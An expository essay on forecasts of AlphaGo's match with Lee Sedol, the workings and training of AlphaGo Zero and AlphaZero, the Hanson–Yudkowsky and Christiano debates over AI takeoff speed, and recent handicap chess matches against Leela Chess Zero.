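On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, 571 people took part in the question *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016). The crowd favoured AlphaGo from 9 February. On 8 March, the day before the first game, it gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. The final forecast was 98%, but the question stayed open until AlphaGo had won the first two games, so that figure does not show what people expected before the match. Forecasters on Metaculus, another public forecasting site, gave AlphaGo a 64% chance.

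Go players were more sceptical. In Uberdude's (2016) forum poll, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 80 of 113 voters expected Lee to win and 23 chose AlphaGo. Five of those 23 seem to have voted after the match, because the poll has 12 votes for the exact result, 4–1 to AlphaGo, but on the day the match ended Uberdude congratulated only seven people on predicting it. Uberdude had expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, but was very unsure because nobody outside DeepMind knew how much AlphaGo had improved since October.

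Years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recalled that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee. The figures from both sites contradict this as a claim about forecasters in general. Yudkowsky replied, correctly, that most people on those sites were not superforecasters, but the only evidence he offered was one superforecaster's comment. The 20% may have come from a different question. On Metaculus, the chance that an AI would beat any professional in 2016 stood at around 20% before DeepMind announced Fan's defeat, and then rose to 90%. AlphaGo therefore surprised forecasters with that announcement in January, not with the match against Lee in March.

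The superforecaster, writing on Good Judgment Open, first gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of beating Lee, then lowered it to 5%. Lee was far stronger than Fan, who would be "very lucky" to win one game in ten against him, but Fan had won two of his ten games against AlphaGo. Chess programs had taken nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov. Myungwan Kim, a Korean professional, had also argued that a program that played mostly against itself would stop improving.

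These numbers do not support 5%, however. If Fan scored 10% against Lee and 20% against AlphaGo, AlphaGo was about 140 Elo points weaker than Lee in October, and a player that much weaker wins a five-game match about 17% of the time. AlphaGo needed to gain only 140 points in five months to make the match even, and it gained nearly 600. The superforecaster did think Fan had played below his true strength, which would justify a somewhat lower figure. Another commenter made a good argument that required no knowledge of Go: DeepMind had chosen the March date itself and put up a $1 million prize, which it would hardly have done if it expected to lose.

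Metaculus forecasts also show how quickly opinion moved once play had begun. After Lee lost the first two games, 73 forecasters gave him a 25% chance in *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* The following January, the community gave only a 1% chance in *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017). The earliest of the questions below is Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015).

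| Question | Crowd's probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI beat a professional in 2016? (after the news about Fan) | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Will AlphaGo beat Lee? (Good Judgment Open, 8 March) | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Will AlphaGo beat Lee? (Metaculus) | 64% | Yes | 0.13 |
| Will Lee win any of the last three games? | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017? | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

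The forecast that overestimated AlphaGo scored worst. After Lee had lost two games, the crowd's forecast implied that he had about a 9% chance of winning each remaining game, if the games were independent.

### AlphaGo Zero's algorithm

For AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, Silver and colleagues removed the human games, the hand-designed inputs and the playouts, and merged the policy and value networks into one. The merged network's input is the stones in the current position and the seven before it, plus the colour to move. Its outputs are a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

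In position $s$, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through $a$, and $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for $a$. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$. The sum under the root is the total number of tries for all moves $b$ from position $s$, and $c$ sets how much the search explores.

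Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has made 100 tries, 60 of them on a move with a probability of 0.40 and an average value of 0.20. That move's bonus is 0.40 × 10/61 = 0.07, for a total of 0.27. Another move has a probability of 0.10 and an average value of 0.15 after four tries. Its bonus is 0.10 × 10/5 = 0.20, for a total of 0.35, so the search tries it next although its average value so far is slightly lower. A move with a probability of 0.001 would start with a bonus of only 0.01 and might go untried for a very long time. In training games, the program therefore mixes random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that it sometimes examines moves to which the network assigns very low probabilities.

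After 1,600 rounds, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program converts the number of tries into a second list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. If one move received 1,200 tries and another 400, they get 0.75 and 0.25. For the first 30 moves of a training game the program picks its move at random with these probabilities, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from, and after that it plays the most-tried move. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and then trains the network on positions from recent games by reducing the loss

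$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

- $z$ is the actual result for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network's estimate $v$ was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.
- The second term multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and changes the sign. If the search says 0.75 and 0.25 and the network says 0.5 and 0.5, the term is 0.69. If the network also says 0.75 and 0.25, it falls to 0.56, the lowest value it can have for that search result.
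- $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. The last term adds a small penalty for large weights, which discourages the network from memorizing its training games. This $c$ is a different constant from the one in the search.

The second term is the main advance on TD-Gammon, which learned only to evaluate positions. A search usually finds a better move than the network would pick without one, so training the network to match the search's choices improves it. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves still. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it as the source of training games if it won more than 55%.

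### Training, hardware and ratings

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice from random weights. The first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. It passed the version that had beaten Lee after 36 hours, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100–0. The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The forum post *Alpha Go Zero comments* gives its writer's earlier guess that learning from scratch would take between three months and several years.

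These times are a poor guide to how much computing the training needed. The finished program played on four TPUs, Google's special chips for neural networks. Scientific American mistakenly reported that these four had done the training, and quoted an AI researcher who called this remarkable. Training used 64 graphics processors (GPUs) just to adjust the weights, and the self-play games needed far more. At roughly 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, 4.9 million games would take one machine about 12 years. To fit them into three days, DeepMind must have had something like 1,500 games running at once.

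| Program | Learned from | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Self-play | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | Self-play | Not stated | 3,055 |

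Under the standard Elo formula, the ratings of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master predict 87 wins for Zero in 100 games, close to the actual 89–11 result. The paper prints the formula with $e$ in place of 10, which would predict only 69 wins. This looks like a slip, since elsewhere the paper equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning, as the standard formula does.

It is less certain how far the ratings can be compared with human ones. The blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Silver and colleagues warn that ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo would be unrealistically high, so they added the formal games against Fan and Lee to anchor the scale. There were only ten of these games, and the human players won one. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017,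 which is firmer evidence of superiority. Those results still don't show how large the margin was, because a player who wins every game could be ahead by any amount.

The last row of the table rates AlphaGo Zero's network without search, choosing moves without looking ahead. It was nearly as strong as the complete program that had beaten Fan, but more than 2,000 points weaker than AlphaGo Zero with search. The network alone had learned to play at a professional level, but it needed search to become superhuman.

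### Human games compared with self-play

To test how much human examples helped, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in the KGS games. This network performed better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting human moves. On a set of professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player and was beating it within 24 hours.

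AlphaGo Zero was also better than the network trained on human games at predicting who would win the professionals' games. Its mean squared error, scaled in the paper to be equivalent to a Brier score, was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the other network. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. (These figures follow the paper's table; one sentence in the text swaps the two networks.) AlphaGo Zero was therefore better at evaluating professionals' moves, though worse at predicting them.

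The experiment compares self-play with imitation alone, so it doesn't show that human knowledge of Go was a handicap. AlphaGo Master, which combined human games with self-play, is a closer test. It used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero and lost to it 89–11. But AlphaGo Master also kept the hand-designed inputs and the playouts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

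AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee does not measure the benefit of training without human games, because the network design also changed. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on one fixed set of self-play games, a newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Together these gains are slightly larger than the difference between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. The results establish that human games were unnecessary for superhuman play, but not how much harm, if any, training on them did.

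AlphaGo Zero's play confirmed much of what people knew about Go. Although it was trained without human games, its network's first choice matched the professional's move in about half of all positions, and the larger network from the 40-day run agreed slightly more often (51.3%). During the first run, it also found five joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study, including the small avalanche, the knight's move pincer and "attach and draw back".

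The self-taught AlphaGo Zero discarded some of the moves it found during training. After 10 hours, the corner move it played most often was a weak one. By 47 hours, it most often played a form of the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner on the point three lines from each edge. This form is common in professional play, but AlphaGo Zero later dropped it for a variation that professionals had not known.

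AlphaGo Zero learned the other parts of the game in a partly familiar order. After 3 hours of training it captured stones greedily, as beginners do, and by 19 hours its play took account of which groups would live and balanced territory against influence. But it learned ladders much later, although they are among the first things people learn. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a single stone far away can decide whether the group escapes. People see the repeating pattern and follow it to the end, but the network had no such rule to apply and probably had to learn the connection between distant parts of the board from many examples.

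### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Go suits this kind of network because a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board. Chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, suit it less well. In chess, pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in one move. In shogi, players can also return captured pieces to the board as their own. Silver, Hubert and colleagues nevertheless applied almost the same method to all three games, under the name AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017).

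AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo Zero in only a few ways. Its network estimated the expected result, with a draw counting as 0, because games could now be drawn. Training no longer used rotations and reflections of the board, which are valid in Go but not in chess or shogi. AlphaZero also generated games with the latest network, without first requiring it to win 55% of games against the previous best. The settings were the same for every game except for the amount of noise, which depended on the typical number of legal moves.

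AlphaZero then played 100 games each against Stockfish, a champion chess program, Elmo, a champion shogi program, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 402 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three days) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 70 |

AlphaZero's achievement in chess was to overtake Stockfish without the evaluation and search techniques that people had spent decades refining. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, using its network to select them. In self-play it also discovered all 12 of the most popular human openings. Headlines reported that it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but 5,000 TPUs were generating games during those hours, and a single TPU would have needed more than two years.

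The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. Only the method was general, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

### The Stockfish objection and its sequel

Chess programmers objected that DeepMind had handicapped Stockfish. Stockfish had only 1 GB of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which is very little for 64 processor threads. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, as it normally can. chess24 summarises the suspicion that Stockfish might have won under fair conditions.

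DeepMind answered most of the criticism of its earlier match against Stockfish with a longer one, published in *Science* in December 2018. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* reports that Stockfish now had 32 GB of memory, 44 processor cores and a database of solved endgames, and that each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won when Stockfish had a book of prepared openings, and against a newer version of Stockfish.

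The score of 57% corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo points, about half that of the first match. The original conditions may therefore have exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage, but they do not account for all of it. The ratio of wins to losses makes AlphaZero's lead look larger than the Elo difference does, because 84% of the games were draws.

The complaint about unequal hardware is harder to settle. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs as well as 44 processor cores, and VentureBeat compares the TPUs to a workstation with several high-end graphics cards. Stockfish could not have used TPUs because its handwritten evaluation ran on ordinary processors. Identical machines would therefore have favoured one design or the other, and there is no neutral way to decide how many processor cores equal one TPU.

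In September 2020 the Stockfish developers released Stockfish 12, which evaluated most positions with a small neural network that ran on ordinary processors. Yu Nasu had invented this type of network for shogi programs in 2018. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can update the network's first layer instead of recalculating it, which makes the network fast enough for a search of millions of positions a second. The new version was clearly stronger than the old one, and Stockfish won most of the leading computer chess tournaments in the following years. By 2024 the developers had deleted the handwritten evaluation.

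Stockfish's developers kept the alpha-beta search, however. AlphaZero's results had cast doubt on the common belief that alpha-beta was the best search for chess, but Stockfish's later success suggests that the belief is sound when alpha-beta is paired with a learned evaluation. The hand-written rules for judging a position became obsolete, but much of what people had worked out about search remained useful. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody has been able to play it against the new Stockfish.

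## The dispute over what AlphaGo Zero showed

Soon after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky used it as evidence in his argument with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The argument began in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints with the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is their word for a fast, local rise in ability, where one AI system improves itself over weeks or even hours until it is far more capable than anything else in the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely. Hanson also expected machines to speed up economic growth enormously, but he thought the gains would be spread across many firms that bought from and copied one another.

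### What they disagreed about in 2008

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its own tools to build better tools, keeps them secret, and then emerges to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw very early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his skilled team worked on the idea for years. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came to dominate any industry. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

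He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor can pull ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if rivals can find out what the leader is doing, share its standards, or supply parts it needs. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its later work. He thought this feedback explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's laboratory had not.

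They also disagreed about why humans have an advantage over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky believed the reason was mainly a better brain design. Hanson gave more weight to culture, since language let people accumulate knowledge over many generations. In 2011 he said that if someone improved the design of a group of humans and left them isolated in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them.

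For AI, this became a disagreement about whether architecture (a system's overall design) or content (the knowledge it contains) matters more. Hanson thought content did. In a 2011 summary, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he called it "quite unlikely" that one team would find an architecture that took it from tiny to world-dominating within weeks. In a later passage quoted by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, Hanson said that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to performance in 60 years of AI research. He wrote this before AlphaGo Zero, so it can serve as a prediction.

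### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) used four observations about AlphaGo Zero to argue that such a program was very unlikely under Hanson's view.

- DeepMind had thrown out centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program had become stronger. On Yudkowsky's reading of Hanson, accumulated knowledge of this kind was supposed to be the barrier to rapid gains.
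- The design was simple, with one neural network and no handmade features, whereas Hanson expected strong systems to need many specialised parts.
- One laboratory was far ahead of everyone else. If AI depended on components from a whole industry, others should have been close behind.
- In two years Go programs had gone from below professional level to far above it, and they had done so without improving their own design. Self-improvement was therefore not even necessary for very fast gains.

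The first observation is true, but DeepMind's experiments did not show that dropping human knowledge caused the gain, and the program rediscovered some of that knowledge itself. The design was simpler than that of earlier versions, and the large gains it brought in DeepMind's own tests are the best evidence in the episode against Hanson's claim about architecture.

However, Yudkowsky's explanation of DeepMind's lead partly supports Hanson. Yudkowsky suggested that others could not copy the program because they lacked Google's special chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. An advantage in chips comes from a large company's spending on hardware rather than from a lone team's brilliant idea. He also attributed the speed of progress to a better and simpler architecture, without mentioning the enormous number of training games that DeepMind had to run in parallel.

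Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. In his words, reality had taken "a more extreme position than I did". But he changed his mind quickly. On 27 January 2016, when DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui, he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue or self-driving cars, was a sign that little time might remain before much more powerful AI.

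### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied within days that computer science had always produced simple tools that outperform humans at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than people, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, beats human judgement at many predictions. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and thought its developers deserved praise for it. But he doubted that it was the last tool anyone would need for human-level AI, "or even remotely close".

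Hanson thought the important question was how fast one system could improve relative to the whole world, across tasks as broad as the economy. Software engineers solve most problems by combining many simple tools, and they usually struggle most with managing the resulting complexity. Architecture could therefore be decisive in a single tool but matter much less in a broad system. In the discussion that followed, he described the AlphaGo Zero news as the difference between having N simple general tools and N + 1. He thought the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems that were both strong and broad, and the human brain was the only candidate so far.

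This reply is consistent with what Hanson had written about Engelbart in 2008, but it is harder to reconcile with his statement about 60 years of AI research. Nearly all the systems from that period were narrow, so if architecture had mattered only modestly for them, it should not have mattered so much in Go. One reader added that earlier game programs were complex combinations of parts, much as Hanson's account would suggest, and that DeepMind had improved on them by removing parts.

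Hanson also estimated that, at past rates of progress, machines might need centuries to match people across the whole economy. That estimate looks poor now, because less than six years later a single network, GPT-4, could write code, translate and pass the bar exam.

### The two readings as likelihood ratios

Suppose that, before October 2017, someone thought there was a 20% chance that a single AI project could one day gain broad ability fast enough to overtake everyone else.

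Yudkowsky would have bet against progress this fast, so even on his view the chance of a program like AlphaGo Zero was well below half. The table below puts it at 30%. The disagreement is about the next column, the chance of seeing AlphaGo Zero in a world where no single project could take off alone. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

| Assumption about a world without foom | Chance if foom is possible | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
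|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture rarely matters, even in narrow systems | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% |
| Architecture sometimes matters a lot in narrow systems | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Tools like AlphaGo Zero turn up regularly | 30% | 27% | 1.1 | 22% |

The top row is close to Yudkowsky's reading and the bottom row to Hanson's. The middle row seems the most reasonable. Hanson had always allowed for powerful narrow tools, which makes a ratio of 3 too high. But sorting and regression are poor precedents for a program that taught itself a skill people had refined for centuries, so a ratio of 1.1 is probably too low.

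### Which features of Go limit the inference

In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer with a background in competitive card games, wrote that Go suits AlphaGo Zero's method because both players see the whole position, nothing happens by chance, the possible moves are limited and known, and the rules determine exactly who has won. He doubted that the method would work in poker, where players hide their cards and self-play might teach habits that an opponent could exploit.

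The program can also practise as much as its owner can pay for. Another commenter estimated that a keen player who plays two games a day for 60 years will finish about 44,000. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days, more than a hundred times as many. The comparison slightly understates human practice, because people also learn from Go problems and from discussing games with stronger players. Nobody can run millions of surgical operations or lawsuits in three days, and a simulator would help only if someone already knew how patients and judges respond.

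Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He wrote that the outside world might contain many facts that even a very fast learner cannot pick up quickly, but that people relying on this for their safety should state it as an explicit assumption and watch for evidence against it. This was a fair request, since people could otherwise dismiss any result by saying that Go is special. One commenter gave a concrete version of the assumption, arguing that nobody can work out facts about China from their own experience alone, so a general AI, like a person, would have to learn most of what it knew from human testimony.

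In the comments, Mowshowitz expected the method to work in chess with almost no changes. A commenter called gjm doubted that it could beat Stockfish on equal hardware, because counting pieces already shows roughly who is ahead in chess, and fast search can work out most of what the count misses. AlphaZero beat Stockfish about six weeks later. gjm then estimated that AlphaZero had used 5,000 times as much processing power, and that the same increase would have made Stockfish about 240 Elo points stronger, so a chess program might still do best without a neural network. Stockfish adopted a small neural network in 2020, which settled that question.

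### How long machines take to cross the human range

Yudkowsky had another argument for sudden gains. He thought people misjudge the scale of intelligence by treating the gap between an average person and Einstein as comparable to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. By most objective measures, he argued, the difference among humans is tiny. So a machine that improved steadily would stay below human level for a long time, then pass almost everyone at nearly the same moment.

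AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found nothing like this in chess, where programs took about 49 years to cross the human range. In 1957 an early program had an Elo rating of about 800, roughly that of a human beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above the highest rating any person had achieved.

Both dates are debatable. The 1957 rating comes from a chart in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find where Moravec got it. Another unsourced chart rates a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which would make the crossing longer. The 2006 date depends on comparing a Swedish list of computer ratings with human ratings, although the two come from different pools of players. Using Deep Blue's win in 1997 as the end date would give 40 years. Under any of these choices, the crossing took decades rather than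 months.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, though records are poor because programs seldom played in tournaments. Katja Grace, who leads the work at AI Impacts, dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and then lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero.

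These results are strong evidence against the idea that the human range is narrow, at least in games. One likely reason the range is wide in games is that human beginners play about as badly as possible. AI Impacts found that the first complete chess program already played at about beginner level, so there was hardly any range below that level to cross. A mouse cannot play chess at all, so the Elo scale cannot measure the distance from mouse to human.

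The answer also depends on which part of the skill range matters. By these figures, the best chess programs gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006. At that rate, going from a typical grandmaster's 2550 to Magnus Carlsen's 2853 would take about seven years. AlphaGo went from beating a low-ranked professional to beating Lee Sedol in five months. People whose jobs depend on an expert skill may care more about those months than about the three decades before them, when programs could not challenge strong players.

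A long crossing can still include a sudden jump near the end. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace says she usually uses "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the system before it. The post discusses whether early human-level systems will mostly improve along existing curves or whether new systems will arrive on much steeper ones. Go seems to fit the steeper pattern, because three decades of slow progress were a poor guide to how fast AlphaGo would improve once DeepMind had started.

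### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became the best-known defender of gradual progress in this debate. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world.

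Christiano defined a slow takeoff in testable terms, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be fast, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

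Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, in a written conversation with Christiano. He granted that every invention has a forerunner with most of the same parts, but denied that the forerunner must have most of the effect. A nuclear pile produces almost nothing until it passes the critical point, when it starts a chain reaction. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of its impact. He said AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with only a small amount of new technology. He also thought regulation would keep useful but limited AI from doubling the economy, so the warning Christiano expected might never appear in the growth figures.

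Christiano answered that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the break. Few people had put serious money into Go before DeepMind did, and large, quick gains are easiest on neglected problems. He expected that by the time anyone is close to transformative AI, the field would resemble a mature industry, with huge sums going into every promising approach and few easy gains left.

He then tried to measure the break. Before AlphaGo, programs had improved by about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's best Go program was about 3,200 points stronger than the best one of 2012, which is

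$$\frac{3200}{200} = 16 \text{ years of progress}$$

in about five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Some of this came from faster hardware during play, and ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate differences at the top. Christiano had started by granting DeepMind a lead of about five years. He raised this to seven to nine, and finally said that his best guess was ten, "which I agree is just a lot bigger than 5".

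Christiano had expressed some of the gains in handicap stones, and Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen that unit in hindsight because it made progress look smooth. Christiano replied that each "stone" stood for a fixed Elo difference and that his chart dated from 2014. The reply is convincing, and the objection matters less given Christiano's own revised figure, a ten-year jump. AI Impacts looked for jumps of that size in the chess record and found none, so AlphaGo was exceptional by Christiano's numbers.

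By this point Yudkowsky and Christiano largely agreed about what had happened in Go, but had not settled whether powerful AI would arrive in a similarly neglected field. The question came up again two months later with EfficientZero, a program that learned old Atari video games with about a quarter as much practice as an earlier DeepMind system, by one estimate. Yudkowsky first suggested that this result falsified Christiano's view. Christiano answered that few people had been working on the problem and that recent yearly gains had been of similar size. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on powerful AI coming from a mainstream, well-funded line of research, and Christiano agreed that it did.

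AlphaGo is weak evidence against that position, because computer Go before DeepMind was nothing like a well-funded industry. But anyone who allows for jumps in every neglected field also needs to specify in advance which fields count as neglected. Christiano offered to do this and repeatedly asked for bets. Yudkowsky mostly declined, saying that he was expressing ignorance about the near future, not a rival forecast, though they eventually agreed on a bet about the mathematical olympiad.

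### Whose predictions did better

In 2023 a reviewer on the forum LessWrong went through the roughly 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and scored the predictions that events had tested. Using a single document reduced the temptation to pick each man's best or worst moments. For each question, the reviewer asked whether the next 15 years would have been more surprising to a reader who had believed Hanson or to one who had believed Yudkowsky.

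| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Slightly less likely than not | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one system carry over to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
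| Did progress depend on much more computing power? | Only a little | Yes | Hanson |
| Was accumulated human knowledge essential? | No | Yes | Unclear |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, and that other weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

The verdict on computing power is the strongest. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. Over the next decade, most advances in AI came with rapidly growing amounts of computation. One commenter objected that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from later research papers than from modern chips. That may be true, but they would still have needed far more than a desktop to train a large model. Another commenter pointed out that a trained language model can run on a laptop. The reviewer replied that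 models small enough to do so were much weaker than the best ones and could not be trained on one.

The verdict on whether AI systems would share what they had learned is less secure. The reviewer noted that engineers reuse trained networks for new tasks and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. Several commenters thought Yudkowsky should win this point, because companies usually train each new model from scratch, and averaging generally works only for networks that began as the same network. Engineers were sharing designs very widely, as Hanson had expected, but learned knowledge was not yet being passed between systems in the way he and Yudkowsky had discussed.

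A more general objection was that the original statements may have been too vague to count as forecasts if people still argue about who was right after the events. This applies especially to the last row of the table, where the answer depends on the system, because AlphaGo Zero needed no human games while GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written.

### What language models add

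During the 2017 discussion, a reader who leaned towards Hanson named two findings that would change their mind. One was a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform. The other was a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. The reader said AlphaGo Zero showed little because it was only one data point.

In a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of its argument also fitted GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI language models of 2019 and 2020. A simple, standard design had beaten many specialised programs, and a year later it improved substantially just by being made bigger. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, these models could attempt translation, arithmetic and programming without separate training for each. Hanson had expected such breadth to require complicated combinations of tools, so this was stronger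 evidence against him than anything in Go.

But it was poor evidence for the rest of Yudkowsky's case. The models got their breadth by absorbing the accumulated human knowledge that he had thought a good architecture could do without. Developers worked hard on choosing that knowledge. The technical report on Google's PaLM 2 credits 18 people for work on its data, more than it credits for work on its architecture. The commenter who had said in 2017 that a general AI would have to rely on human testimony described these systems better than either Hanson or Yudkowsky.

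No laboratory stayed far ahead, either. With a year's hindsight, Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of its competitors, whereas Christiano thought DeepMind had beaten the trend in Go by ten years. A two-year lead could still be decisive if the leading system could speed up its own development, a possibility Yudkowsky had stressed since 2008. Neither AlphaGo Zero nor GPT-3 tested that possibility, because people designed both systems and all their successors at the time.

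## Games since 2017: margin, reliability and breadth

### Chess with missing pieces

Programs now win almost every game against people on equal terms, so the more informative matches since 2017 have been those with a handicap. In chess, the stronger side can give "odds" by starting without one of its pieces. If the match is then close, the value of the missing piece roughly measures the difference in skill.

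Most of the recent odds games involve Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs its odds versions on his home computers. The first version, which used one of Leela's ordinary networks, played without a knight against grandmaster David Navara in March 2024. Navara won six games, drew two and lost two. By December the developers had trained a network specially for odds games, and Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, won one game against it, drew seven and lost six. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports both matches. Navara's score of 70% and Liang's of 32% suggest that the program gained about 280 Elo points in nine months, although both matches were short.

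Those games were fast, but in January 2025 Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had advised Deep Blue's engineers, played eight slow games against Leela at knight odds. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin won two, lost one and drew five, while Leela spent only about a second on each move. The next day Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played blitz at the same odds and lost 8½–½.

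Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match against Aleksandr Lenderman at an intermediate speed. Other matches have used larger handicaps. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games at rook odds, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a contest in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponents gave up only a knight.

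| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time per player | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | 8 | 44% |
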